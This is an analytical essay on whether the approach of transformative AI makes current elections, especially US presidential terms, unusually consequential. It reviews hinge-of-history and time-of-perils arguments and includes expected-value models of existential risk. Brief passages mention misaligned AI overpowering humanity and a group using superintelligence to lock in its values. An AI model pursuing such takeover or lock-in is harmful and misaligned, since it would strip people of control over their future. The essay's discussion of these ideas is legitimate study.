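# Does the approach of transformative AI make today's political choices unusually important?

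## The claim that AI raises the stakes of politics

Some transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind), philosophers and AI researchers believe that humanity is passing through a short period in which rapid technological change will settle its long-run fate. They mostly have artificial intelligence in mind. Some of them conclude that an election, law or appointment during this period deserves far more weight than it would at an ordinary time. Most people who have made this argument in writing have written about American presidential elections.

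Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The transition is the years in which companies and governments develop transformative AI and it spreads through the economy and the state. The decisive choices are the decisions people will make during the transition that settle whether it ends well or badly. Any political outcome has ordinary effects, on taxes, courts, schools and wars. If it also affects the transition, its extra weight is the importance it gains from that effect. People disagree about how large the extra weight is and whether it should change what anyone does.

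### How the idea of a critical period arose

The idea is older than today's AI industry. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Technology had so far improved at the speed of human thought, he argued, but machines smarter than humans would improve it faster. They could also improve intelligence itself, so each generation of machines would take less time to build than the one before. Vinge called the point where this begins the singularity, and thought that existing ways of predicting the world would stop working there.

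Vinge gave politics a small role. He thought governments could not stop the process even if they all feared it, because each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. But humans start the process, so they have some freedom to set its "initial conditions", much as a small push can set off an avalanche. Vinge conceded that people may not be able to tell which push is the right one, and anyone who bases a voting recommendation on his forecast has to address that uncertainty.

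A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan argued in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that "our leverage on the future is high just now", for reasons that do not depend on machine intelligence. For the first time, a species can wipe itself out and can also travel to other planets. Both powers come from the same technology and arrive within a few centuries of each other, on a planet 4.5 billion years old. A moment picked at random from the planet's history would have less than a one in ten million chance of falling in those centuries, assuming they span less than 450 years.

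The phrase "time of perils" also comes from Sagan. It now names the hypothesis that existential risk is high at present but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, or a process that could cause one. Readers tend to overlook the predicted fall in risk, but MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, explains why it is needed. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, which removes much of the reason for treating survival this century as enormously valuable. If the risk will be higher later, the later period may be more important.

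MacAskill's title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he called the present the "hinge of history", a period whose choices matter more for the long run than those of other periods. He pointed to the speed of scientific change since about 1800 and to the prospect that humans would soon be able to alter themselves and their successors. He also thought that humanity, if it survived this period, could spread across the galaxy. As MacAskill observes, Parfit made the claim only in passing in his books, without arguing for it. In a 2015 talk he gave one argument, that people who live on several planets are harder to wipe out than people who live on one. MacAskill himself doubts the hinge claim, at least on his own reading of it.

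*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, connected concern about machine intelligence with concern about human survival. It appeared in a transhumanist periodical, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom wrote that humankind might be approaching a "critical phase". He classified risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and he called a risk "existential" only if it affects everyone and allows no recovery. By his definition, a Nazi-style empire that covered the world for a decade and then fell would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. This matters for the political argument because the harm done by a terrible government, however great, is not existential unless something makes its effects permanent.

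Bostrom described what could happen if a small group controlled the first superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond any human one. The group could choose the machine's goals, form a stable world government, and leave a future that reflected only its own values. This is now called lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes almost impossible to change. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

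Bostrom recommended research, a framework for international action, and differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. He made no recommendations about voting, and he warned that neither one country nor even most countries, acting alone, could substantially reduce many of these risks. By itself, this warning counts against giving much weight to any national election. But he also wanted powerful states to stay ready, as a last resort, to act pre-emptively against a country developing a world-destroying technology without safeguards. In that situation, it would matter very much who led the powerful state, though Bostrom did not draw this inference.

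By 2020 the idea had reached a general readership. In *The Precipice*, published that year, Toby Ord dated the dangerous period from the first atomic bomb. He estimated the chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century at roughly one in a hundred, and the chance of existential catastrophe in the twenty-first at one in six. He called these best guesses, open to revision. He inferred from them that the period must be short, ending within a few centuries when people either reduce the risk or fall victim to it. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting five centuries and a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten.

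Ord's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 shows why it is tempting to infer that if a period is important, it matters who holds office during it. President John F. Kennedy had agreed that American forces would strike Cuba at once if a U-2 reconnaissance plane went down. When Soviet forces shot one down, he changed his mind and did not order the strike. He did not know that the Soviets had more than ninety tactical nuclear weapons on the island, ready to use against an invasion fleet. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have led to nuclear war at between 10 and 50 per cent, but adds that such a war might well not have ended civilisation.

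On the same Saturday, American warships were harassing a Soviet submarine whose captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and refused his consent. The story is good evidence that one person's judgement can matter enormously, but it is weaker evidence that elections choose that person, since no electorate had put Arkhipov there.

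### From the period to the ballot

Sagan, Parfit and Ord all thought in terms of centuries. Three centuries contain seventy-five presidential terms, so a reader could accept everything they wrote and still have no reason to treat the next election as special. Vinge's dates provide a reason, because if superhuman intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030, it will arrive within a span of seven terms.

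In February 2012 the website SingularityHub asked how a believer in the singularity should vote. The question was reasonable on Vinge's timetable, which left five presidential elections, including that year's, before the latest date he gave for the singularity.

The strongest claim for the importance of a single election came four years later and did not concern AI. In *We're Speeding Toward a Climate Change Catastrophe* (2016), an essay published that April in the online magazine Salon, Phil Torres wrote that one could plausibly call the coming presidential election the most important political event in the history of human civilisation. Torres began with a campaign slogan of Senator Marco Rubio, who had recently left the Republican race and had repeatedly called the election the most important in a generation. Torres agreed with Rubio's conclusion but rejected his reasons, arguing that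 the election mattered because some of the problems facing the next president were global and would affect many generations.

One of these was nuclear terrorism. The Salon essay cites a 2005 survey of 85 national security experts, whose average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 29.2 per cent. It also cites the Harvard scholar Graham Allison, who judged in 2004 that a nuclear bomb would more likely than not destroy a major American city before 2014. Both deadlines had passed without an attack when the essay appeared. Luck may explain this, as Torres suggested, but the estimates may also have been too high.

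Torres argued mainly from climate change, relying on a 2016 paper in which more than twenty scientists described the next few decades as a brief window for limiting climate changes that could last up to 10,000 years. Because the United States was the leading superpower and the second-biggest polluter, its next president would have unusual influence during that window over changes that would shape the world for hundreds of generations. The essay then criticized both front-runners on climate, Donald Trump far more severely than Hillary Clinton.

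Torres's argument about climate applies to AI almost unchanged, since a powerful state is again acting within a short window, with lasting effects. The argument also has the same weakness. A window of a few decades contains about five to ten presidential terms, and Torres gave no reason to single out the one that began in 2017.

Others made the same claim, before and after. Salon's *If 2016 was the most important election in history* (2018) recalls that a number of commentators and politicians had described the 2016 election this way, and defends them against the charge of hyperbole, also on climate grounds. Brune (2020) applied the claim to the 2020 election in *This Election May Be the Most Important One Ever*, written for the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation that was putting more resources into that year's races than into any before. Each of these claims could be true,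 because every election can be the most important so far if the stakes keep rising. But politicians and campaigners of all persuasions say this every four years, so their saying it is almost no evidence that it is true, and the AI version has to be judged on its premises.

People were making that version of the claim by the 2024 campaign. About five months before the vote, some effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible) argued that there was a decent chance that critical decisions about transformative AI would be made in 2025–2028, during the winner's term. They expected government to matter especially if AI companies or other states turned out to be untrustworthy. The candidates also differed on a specific AI policy. President Biden's administration had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump had promised to repeal it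 on his first day. Unlike the claims about a critical century, this claim is about a particular term of office, so events can count against it fairly soon.

As of October 2026, that term is not quite half over. AI systems do a growing share of skilled work in programming, mathematics and research, mostly under human direction. They have not changed society as much as agriculture or industry did, so transformative AI has not arrived, though the transition may well have begun. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but his outer date of 2030 has not yet passed.

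### The chain of premises

Written out in full, the argument for giving a present election extra weight has five premises.

1. The period is exceptional: its choices matter more for the long run than those of other periods.
2. The decisive choices fall within reach of this term. They come while the winner is in office, or soon enough afterwards that what the winner set up still governs them.
3. The office-holder can affect those choices, and rivals for the office would affect them differently.
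4. The effect lasts. Either a successor cannot undo it, or the decisive moment comes before a successor has the chance.
5. People deciding now can tell which outcome is the better one for the long run. Call this the direction.

The conclusion is only as strong as the product of the five. Write $p_1$ for the probability of the first premise, $p_2$ for the probability of the second given that the first is true, and so on down the list. The probability that the whole chain holds is then

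$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5.$$

A person who gives each premise 90 per cent should give the chain 59 per cent. At 70 per cent each, the chain falls to 17 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, to 3 per cent. The "given that" matters because the premises are not independent. Someone may think that presidents have little say over AI in a normal year but would have a lot in the year transformative AI arrives. Only the second opinion belongs in $p_3$, because using the first would understate that person's confidence in the chain.

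A low product does not refute the argument, because its defenders reason by expected value, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If the entire future of humanity is at stake, a 3 per cent chance of improving it may still be worth more than anything else on the ballot. A critic therefore has to show that one of the factors is close to zero, or object to letting small probabilities of vast results dominate a decision.

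If any of the first four premises fails, the election keeps its ordinary importance and little is lost. Failure of the fifth is more serious, because the stakes remain as high as the argument claims and a person who acts on it is as likely to make things worse as better. Philosophers call this cluelessness, meaning that there are no good grounds for thinking an act's long-run effects are good rather than bad. The value of $p_5$ must therefore account for the chance of being wrong as well as the chance of being right. Suppose a voter is 70 per cent sure that candidate A is better for the transition, and that the gain from being right equals the loss from being wrong. The expected benefit of an A victory is then 70 minus 30, or 40 per cent of the full gain, so $p_5$ should be 0.4. For a voter who is 50 per cent sure, it should be zero.

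The political conclusion draws on the writers who developed the idea of a critical period, but few of them committed themselves to all five premises it needs. Sagan and Parfit defended versions of the first. Vinge believed the first, gave dates that make the second possible, and had doubts about the third and the fifth. Bostrom gave reasons for the first and described how the fourth could come true, but expected national action alone to do little against many of the risks.

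### Three meanings of "consequential"

People who call an election the most consequential in history may mean any of three things, and they can easily prove one and then claim another.

People who say AI raises the stakes of an election may mean that a great deal is at stake while the winner is in office. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century is a figure of this kind. It describes the danger, so it would be the same if the two candidates had identical plans.

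People who say that AI raises the stakes of an election may mean that the result changes what happens. The stakes then depend on how different the world would be if one candidate won rather than the other. There may be no difference even when everyone's survival is at risk, as with an asteroid that no government could deflect. MacAskill says much the same about the time of perils, arguing that a high risk of extinction that nobody could reduce would interest historians but would not help anyone decide what to do.

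Or they may mean that one citizen can change the result. The presidency was decided by 537 votes in Florida in 2000 and by 42,918 votes across three states in 2020, so a campaigner in a swing state can have a real chance of tipping an election. A voter in a state that one party always wins has almost no chance, and most of the world's population cannot vote in American elections. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic who, even if this were the most influential moment in history, would have no access to the opportunities that made it so.

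Influence depends on knowledge as well as access. MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the amount of good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, given what they are in a position to know. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. In his terms, that moment was pivotal but not influential. The reverse is also possible. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics, but chose not to, had great influence in this sense without changing history.

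Americans elected Kennedy in November 1960, almost two years before the missile crisis. His opponent, Richard Nixon, might have ordered the strike on Cuba. If so, the election was pivotal, but voters could not have known why at the time. Voters in an election during the transition to transformative AI would know why their choice mattered only if they could foresee, at least roughly, which decisions about AI are coming and how each candidate would make them.

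## Test whether the present period is exceptional

The first premise is that the present period is exceptional. The philosopher William MacAskill has examined it more closely than most writers who assert it, and in 2020 he concluded that it was probably false. He has since changed his mind about how soon AI could transform the world, which changes one part of his argument but leaves much of the rest unaffected.

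### MacAskill's prior

MacAskill wants to know whether philanthropists should give now or save, so he measures a time's influence by the expected good of spending resources directly, excluding investment. Money that earns 5 per cent a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future loses almost nothing they care about by waiting two centuries, so they have a good reason to wait unless the present is an unusually good time to spend. MacAskill's version of the hinge claim is therefore a strong one, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, out of an astronomical number.

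A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering evidence specific to it. MacAskill sets his by treating each person as a random draw from the whole population. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a resident's prior for being one of its hundred funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. For influence over the long run, the population includes everyone still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even a billion people per century would add up to ten thousand trillion. If humanity also settled a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, the total would reach a trillion trillion. The prior for being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, it is one in a hundred million.

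Strong evidence can make an unlikely claim probable. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability if it is false. Raising a claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about ten million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance gives a factor of about three, and that a factor of 100 conventionally counts as decisive. The case for a hinge of history consists of informal arguments, mostly about events that have not happened, and few outside critics had tested them when he wrote. He sees no reason to treat these arguments as millions of times stronger evidence than a good trial.

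MacAskill also finds it "fishy" to claim that we live at the most important moment in history. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, and a jumbled order raises no suspicion, but if the cards come out in perfect order, the likelier explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who seem to be living at the most important moment should suspect an error in their reasoning, because people are bad at judging such things and notice the events around them more than those they cannot see. His example of such an error is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

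### Which prior to use

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to how MacAskill sets up the calculation. MacAskill's claim can only be true if humanity survives, because people alive today can't be among the most influential of a vast number of people unless that many come to exist. Anyone who knew the claim to be true would therefore know that humanity was not about to die out, and would see no urgency in preventing extinction. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that the period is decisive because humanity might not survive it.

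Mogensen therefore treats the size of the future population as uncertain. Let $N$ be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. For a known $N$, the prior for being among the million most influential is $1/N$. For an unknown $N$, it is the average of $1/N$ over all the possible values:

$$\Pr(\text{among the top million}) = \sum_n \frac{1}{n}\Pr(N=n) = E\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

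The prior depends on the average of $1/N$, not on $1/E(N)$, which is one divided by the average population. The two can differ enormously because short futures dominate the average of $1/N$, while long futures dominate the average of $N$. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is the last, a million people are one in 7,700 of everyone left, so the prior is at least a tenth of that, or one in 77,000. This is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

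Raising Mogensen's figure to a probability of one in ten requires a Bayes factor of about 8,600. That is far less than ten million, but informal arguments rarely provide evidence that strong either. Most of the added probability also comes from the case where humanity is about to end, in which the claim compares people alive today only with each other. Mogensen set out only to remove the absurdly small prior, and his argument does that, but it doesn't make the hinge claim likely.

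Toby Ord proposed another prior, a Jeffreys prior, in an online exchange with MacAskill. It is a standard way of starting from near-ignorance, and in this case it favours people who come early in the sequence. MacAskill agrees that early people may well have more influence, but he wants arguments for that rather than a prior that assumes it. He adds that Ord's result depends heavily on which people one counts, and that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past.

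Much of this dispute disappears when the comparison covers a shorter period. Nobody can confidently pass resources to people a million years from now, so a person deciding today mainly needs to know how this century compares with the next few. MacAskill considers a claim restricted to the next thousand years and still thinks it unlikely, but the prior is then no longer astronomically small. A thousand years contain ten centuries, so this one starts with a one in ten chance of being the most influential, and evidence with a Bayes factor of nine would raise that to one in two.

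### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's other argument does not depend on the prior. People's ability to do good has grown through history, mainly because they have come to know more. Knowledge will probably keep growing, so later people will probably be able to do more good with the same resources. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, and thought slavery was natural. If such a person had wanted to improve the long-run future, we would prefer that they had left us their money rather than spent it on their own ideas.

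The comparison with 1970 is closer, since by then people knew that technology could destroy them. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began to study the ethics of future populations seriously only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill expects people to eventually see similar gaps in our own knowledge. Nobody knows how large a disaster civilisation could recover from, and there is no settled theory of how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit.

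Mogensen points out that it is strange to say influence grows over time, when earlier people shaped everything that came after them. The claim can be true in MacAskill's sense because his measure of influence excludes investment, but he does not clearly distinguish investment from direct spending. Time spent winning people over to impartial altruism counts as investment, but lasting changes to a society's values, such as those made by a religious institution, seem to count as direct spending.

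Mogensen also thinks MacAskill compares the wrong quantities. Someone choosing between spending and saving needs to know which does more good today. If the good done by each has risen at the same rate since 1600, the historical record gives no reason to save.

The induction is also weak because it assumes that future people will still have choices to make. Those who believe in a hinge of history think this assumption might be false. After extinction or a lock-in, greater wisdom in 2200 would be useless. The fact that the trend has continued so far is weak evidence that neither will happen.

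The choice between spending now and saving for later matters less for elections than for charity, because voters cannot save their votes for a later election. Donors can still invest money they would have given to a campaign.

### What is unusual about the present

MacAskill accepts that the present is an unusual time. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. If it grew by only 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years, there would be $10^{19}$ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at anything like the present rate must therefore stop fairly soon by historical standards. While it lasts, people are inventing things unusually quickly, so they are more likely to discover whichever technologies turn out to be decisive. MacAskill thinks that anyone who sees at least a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually high growth should also see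 at least a 10 per cent chance that we are living in the most influential ten thousand years. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, 10 per cent gives this century a one in a thousand chance of being the most influential.

Humanity also still lives on a single planet. Anyone can speak to almost anyone else immediately, and a given sum of money is a far larger share of all wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread over many stars. MacAskill thinks this should move people a long way towards the hinge claim. But humans may stay on or near the Earth for tens of thousands of years, so this evidence, like the evidence from growth, suggests that the next few thousand years are special but does little to single out this century.

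A rapid AI transition would make a much shorter period exceptional. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, would produce about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. According to Forethought, the research organisation behind the paper, the cognitive labour available from AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, which no human workforce could match. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, total research effort would begin to grow at closer to the rate for AI.

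The argument does not depend on AI improving itself in a runaway loop. According to a summary that accompanied *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the speed-up would come even if companies soon stopped adding computing power and algorithms improved more slowly. Forethought thinks the speed-up may well begin before 2030. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He now counts the period ahead among the most critical humanity has faced.

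If he and Moorhouse are right, the evidence from growth becomes much more specific, because the fastest stretch of technological change in history would last about ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes challenges people would face in that time, including new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and digital beings whose interests might deserve moral consideration. Many of the decisions would be hard to reverse, and they would come in quick succession.

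However, the forecast depends on AI first replacing human researchers. Some research also depends on experiments, clinical trials and new factories, which extra thinking cannot speed up by the same factor.

Speed also worsens a problem that MacAskill raised in 2020. Influence in his sense depends on knowing what one's resources will do, and rapid change makes long-term plans unreliable. If a century's worth of change happened in a decade, each decision would matter more and people would have less time to understand it. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, thought that he and his colleagues would probably have taken much greater risks if they had had to decide in 24 hours instead of thirteen days.

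### Why high risk is not enough

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that even if the present period is very dangerous, reducing the danger is not necessarily overwhelmingly important, let alone more important than anything else a government does. Using a simple model that he credits to Ord, he shows that a high level of risk does nothing by itself to support giving risk reduction such importance, and on some assumptions counts against it.

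Let each century of human existence have the value $v$, and let the risk of extinction be $r$ in every century, for ever. The expected value of the future is the sum over all centuries of $v$ multiplied by the chance of surviving that long:

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The future is worth $4v$ if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and $999v$ if it is 0.1 per cent.

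Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by $fr$. Survival secures this century, worth $v$, and the expected future after it, worth $v(1-r)/r$. Together these come to $v/r$, so the value of the policy is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The risk $r$ cancels out. If the risk is higher, the policy has a better chance of preventing a catastrophe, but the future it protects is shorter in the same proportion.

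If the risk is 20 per cent, a policy that cuts it by 1 per cent of its level, to 19.8 per cent, raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. Since survival is worth $5v$, the policy is worth $0.01v$, which is a hundredth of a century's value, or about one year of everything humanity does and enjoys. The same proportional cut to a risk of 2 per cent would also be worth $0.01v$. Most policies achieve far less than that, so the model gives no reason to neglect existential risk. But it rules out the astronomical figures that would let existential risk outweigh every other concern.

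The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose this century's risk is still 20 per cent, but the risk falls to 0.1 per cent per century afterwards. The future beyond this century is then worth $999v$, and adding this century's $v$ gives $1{,}000v$. The same policy still adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is worth $0.002 \times 1{,}000v$, or $2v$, which is 200 times as much as before.

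This is why the argument for overwhelming importance needs a time of perils. If the danger lasts $N$ centuries and the safe future after it is worth $V_{\text{safe}}$, Thorstad's general formula for the value of the policy is

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}.$$

The first term can never exceed $fv$, so any very large value has to come from the second. The second term shrinks with every extra century of danger, because humanity has to survive all of them to reach safety. The table applies the formula to the same policy, a 1 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk.

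| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2v | 0.16v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.28v | 0.01v |
| 0.01% | 20v | 16v | 2.7v | 0.01v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The first faces this risk only for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so it makes sense for them to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to make their remaining days pleasant.

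The policy's value can also be large if later centuries are worth more than this one. Under a constant 20 per cent risk, the policy is worth $0.05v$ if the value of a century grows linearly with time, and $0.45v$ if it grows with the square of time. If it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the policy is worth about $6v$, more than it was worth with a one-century danger and no growth. Thorstad urges caution about cubic growth. Demographers expect the human population to shrink eventually, and the expansion would have to start soon to make much difference. The time of perils is therefore the most plausible way to get a very large value, though not the only one.

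### Will the danger pass?

The table shows that risk must fall soon and steeply. Parfit and Sagan both thought that settling space could reduce it. A settlement on a second planet would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at about one in ten thousand, against one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth. Colonies around other stars might have years of warning, but we probably won't be able to establish them for millennia.

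Defenders of space settlement can fairly reply that an engineered plague could not easily enter a colony whose people live behind airlocks and monitor their air. These precautions protect well against accidents but less well against attackers determined to reach everyone. Some writers also fear that settling space would give states new ways to fight.

Sagan thought the basic problem was that humanity had gained power faster than wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole can acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, as a person does when growing up. Thorstad asks how much these virtues could achieve. If a state with a twentieth of the world's people joined a world government, it would be helping to protect twenty times as many people as before. That might give it twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk, but cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent requires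 a two-hundredfold reduction.

This comparison overlooks that a world government would also remove much of the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons, and the resulting fall in risk need not be proportional to the number of people the government serves. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such a change should come quickly. Voters might reject leaders much more patient than themselves.

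Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument in 2020. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, existential risk at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\, C_t^{\epsilon} H_t^{-\beta},$$

where $C_t$ is the output of consumer goods, $H_t$ is the output of safety, and the other symbols on the right are constants. Under a range of conditions, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

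Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but has two main doubts about it. The model makes consumption the source of risk, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered diseases blame technology. It also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way. In practice, each country would like the others to pay for safety, and politicians face short election cycles. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

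Thorstad leaves artificial intelligence out of his paper because he considers the subject too large. This is a big omission here, because many people who believe in a time of perils now expect AI to end it. As Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes their view, existential risk is high mainly because somebody may build powerful AI that is misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend. They think aligned AI, if people build it instead, will help remove the other dangers and keep risk low for a very long time.

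Carl Shulman, whom Rethink Priorities quote, thinks the rate of catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources. He also argues that AI could make enforcement stable, because the same automated police could uphold a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, which no human institution could do. He considers a better than even chance of reaching such a state enough, since even half of a billion years is a very long time.

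Thorstad's constant rate of risk fits asteroid strikes and nuclear war much better than it fits the arrival of superintelligence. An asteroid strike or a nuclear war can happen in any year, so the chance of one adds up for as long as the threat exists. The arrival of superintelligence is more like a one-time event. It may prove impossible, in which case the danger never existed, and if humanity gets through it safely, the danger may not return.

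Even if humanity gets through the present period safely, the future could still go badly. Rethink Priorities raises the possibility that even aligned AI would lead people to invent dangerous technologies faster than they could learn to control them. Humanity might survive one time of perils and die out in another, or last a very long time but treat animals so badly that the result was worse than no future at all. Stable enforcement would also have to serve good ends, because a machine that could uphold a wise treaty forever could also keep a tyrant in power forever.

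### How small a chance is enough

Rethink Priorities breaks the AI version of the argument into 18 premises, all controversial to some degree. It thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, possibly below 1 per cent. It does not assign a probability to each premise, and it concedes that a reader might find some of them unnecessary. Several premises are also likely to be true or false together. An AI capable of overpowering humanity could, if aligned, do a great deal about other dangers, so anyone who accepts that AI could become that powerful has accepted part of the case that it could reduce those dangers.

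Even an unlikely time of perils can greatly raise the expected value of reducing risk now. Suppose a person gives a 10 per cent chance to a time of perils, in which the danger lasts one century and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent per century, and a 90 per cent chance to a constant risk of 20 per cent per century. The policy from the earlier example is then worth about $0.21v$, or 21 times its value under constant risk. If the chance of a time of perils is 1 per cent, the policy is worth about $0.03v$, or three times its value under constant risk. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the policy is worth only about a fifth more than under constant risk.

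These figures depend heavily on how low the later risk falls. If it falls to one in a million per century, humanity can expect to last about a hundred million years, and the policy is worth $2{,}000v$ if we are in a time of perils. Even a one in a thousand chance of that contributes $2v$. People who think a small chance is enough must therefore either believe, as Shulman does, that the risk will be almost zero after the dangerous period, or accept that very small chances contribute little.

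One common reply to Thorstad is weaker than it looks. The reply is that nobody knows the true level of risk, and that a civilisation that has survived for a long time has probably faced a low one throughout. Suppose the risk per century is either 20 per cent for ever or 0.1 per cent for ever, with even odds. After ten centuries of survival, the odds are about nine to one that it is the lower figure. A long future is then much more likely than it would be under a constant 20 per cent risk. But a 1 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth $0.01v$ in both worlds, so its average value is also $0.01v$. In this example, the high risk is in one world and the long future is in the other. The value rises only if a single world has high risk now and low risk later.

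People disagree about how surprising it would be for the risk to climb steeply and then drop almost to nothing for good. A sceptic can argue that few quantities in nature follow this pattern, and that people rarely forget how to make a dangerous technology once they know. A defender can answer that *Homo sapiens* has lasted some 300,000 years, which shows that the risk was low until recently. On this view, the rise is the surprising part, and anyone who accepts it should not find a later fall much stranger than a risk that stays high permanently.

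Neither side can settle the question from the shape of a curve, because the answer depends so much on what AI turns out to do. Still, nobody has good grounds for the great confidence needed to put the chance that aligned AI ends the danger below one in a thousand. Whether a modest probability of an enormous benefit should govern decisions is a separate dispute.

### From a critical century to a critical term

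The first premise does not require the present to be the most influential time ever. If the forty-first century turned out to be the most influential in a billion years, any large effect that choices in this century have on survival would be just as large. MacAskill replies that an altruist should then send resources to the better time. That is sound advice about money, but voters can't save their votes for a later century. His argument is stronger when applied to superintelligence. Anyone who believes, with Bostrom, that the first superintelligence may decide how all the accessible universe is used is in effect claiming that this is the decisive moment for the whole future, and needs enough evidence to overcome that claim's low prior. Someone who expects AI only to make the next few decades far more important than usual needs much less evidence.

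Even a critical century contains twenty-five presidential terms, so someone who was certain that the decisive choices would come in a single term this century, but had no idea which, would give each term a 4 per cent chance. The compressed decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe contains only two and a half terms, so the same reasoning would give a full term inside it a 40 per cent chance. A term that ended before the decade began would get zero, although its laws and appointments might still be in force when the choices came. The probability of the second premise therefore depends on the dates of the decisive period.

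## Check whether the decisive choices fall within a term of office

The present US presidential term ends on 20 January 2029 and the next on 20 January 2033. In November 2026 Americans will also elect House members, who will serve from January 2027 to January 2029, and senators, who will serve until January 2033. The second premise requires the decisive choices to fall within one of these terms.

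Published forecasts mostly give dates for milestones in AI rather than for the decisive choices themselves, and forecasters define the milestones very differently.

### What the forecasters are dating

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the detailed scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an automated coder, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, saw an even chance of this by mid-2028, which falls in the present term. His colleague Eli Lifland saw an even chance by mid-2030, in the next term. In August 2026 the group reported that its forecasts had become slightly earlier.

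A company could have an automated coder before much changed outside the software industry. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is closer to transformative AI. A reader commenting on its August update quoted Kokotajlo's median for this as November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. If the quotation is right, a three-month delay would move the milestone into the next presidential term.

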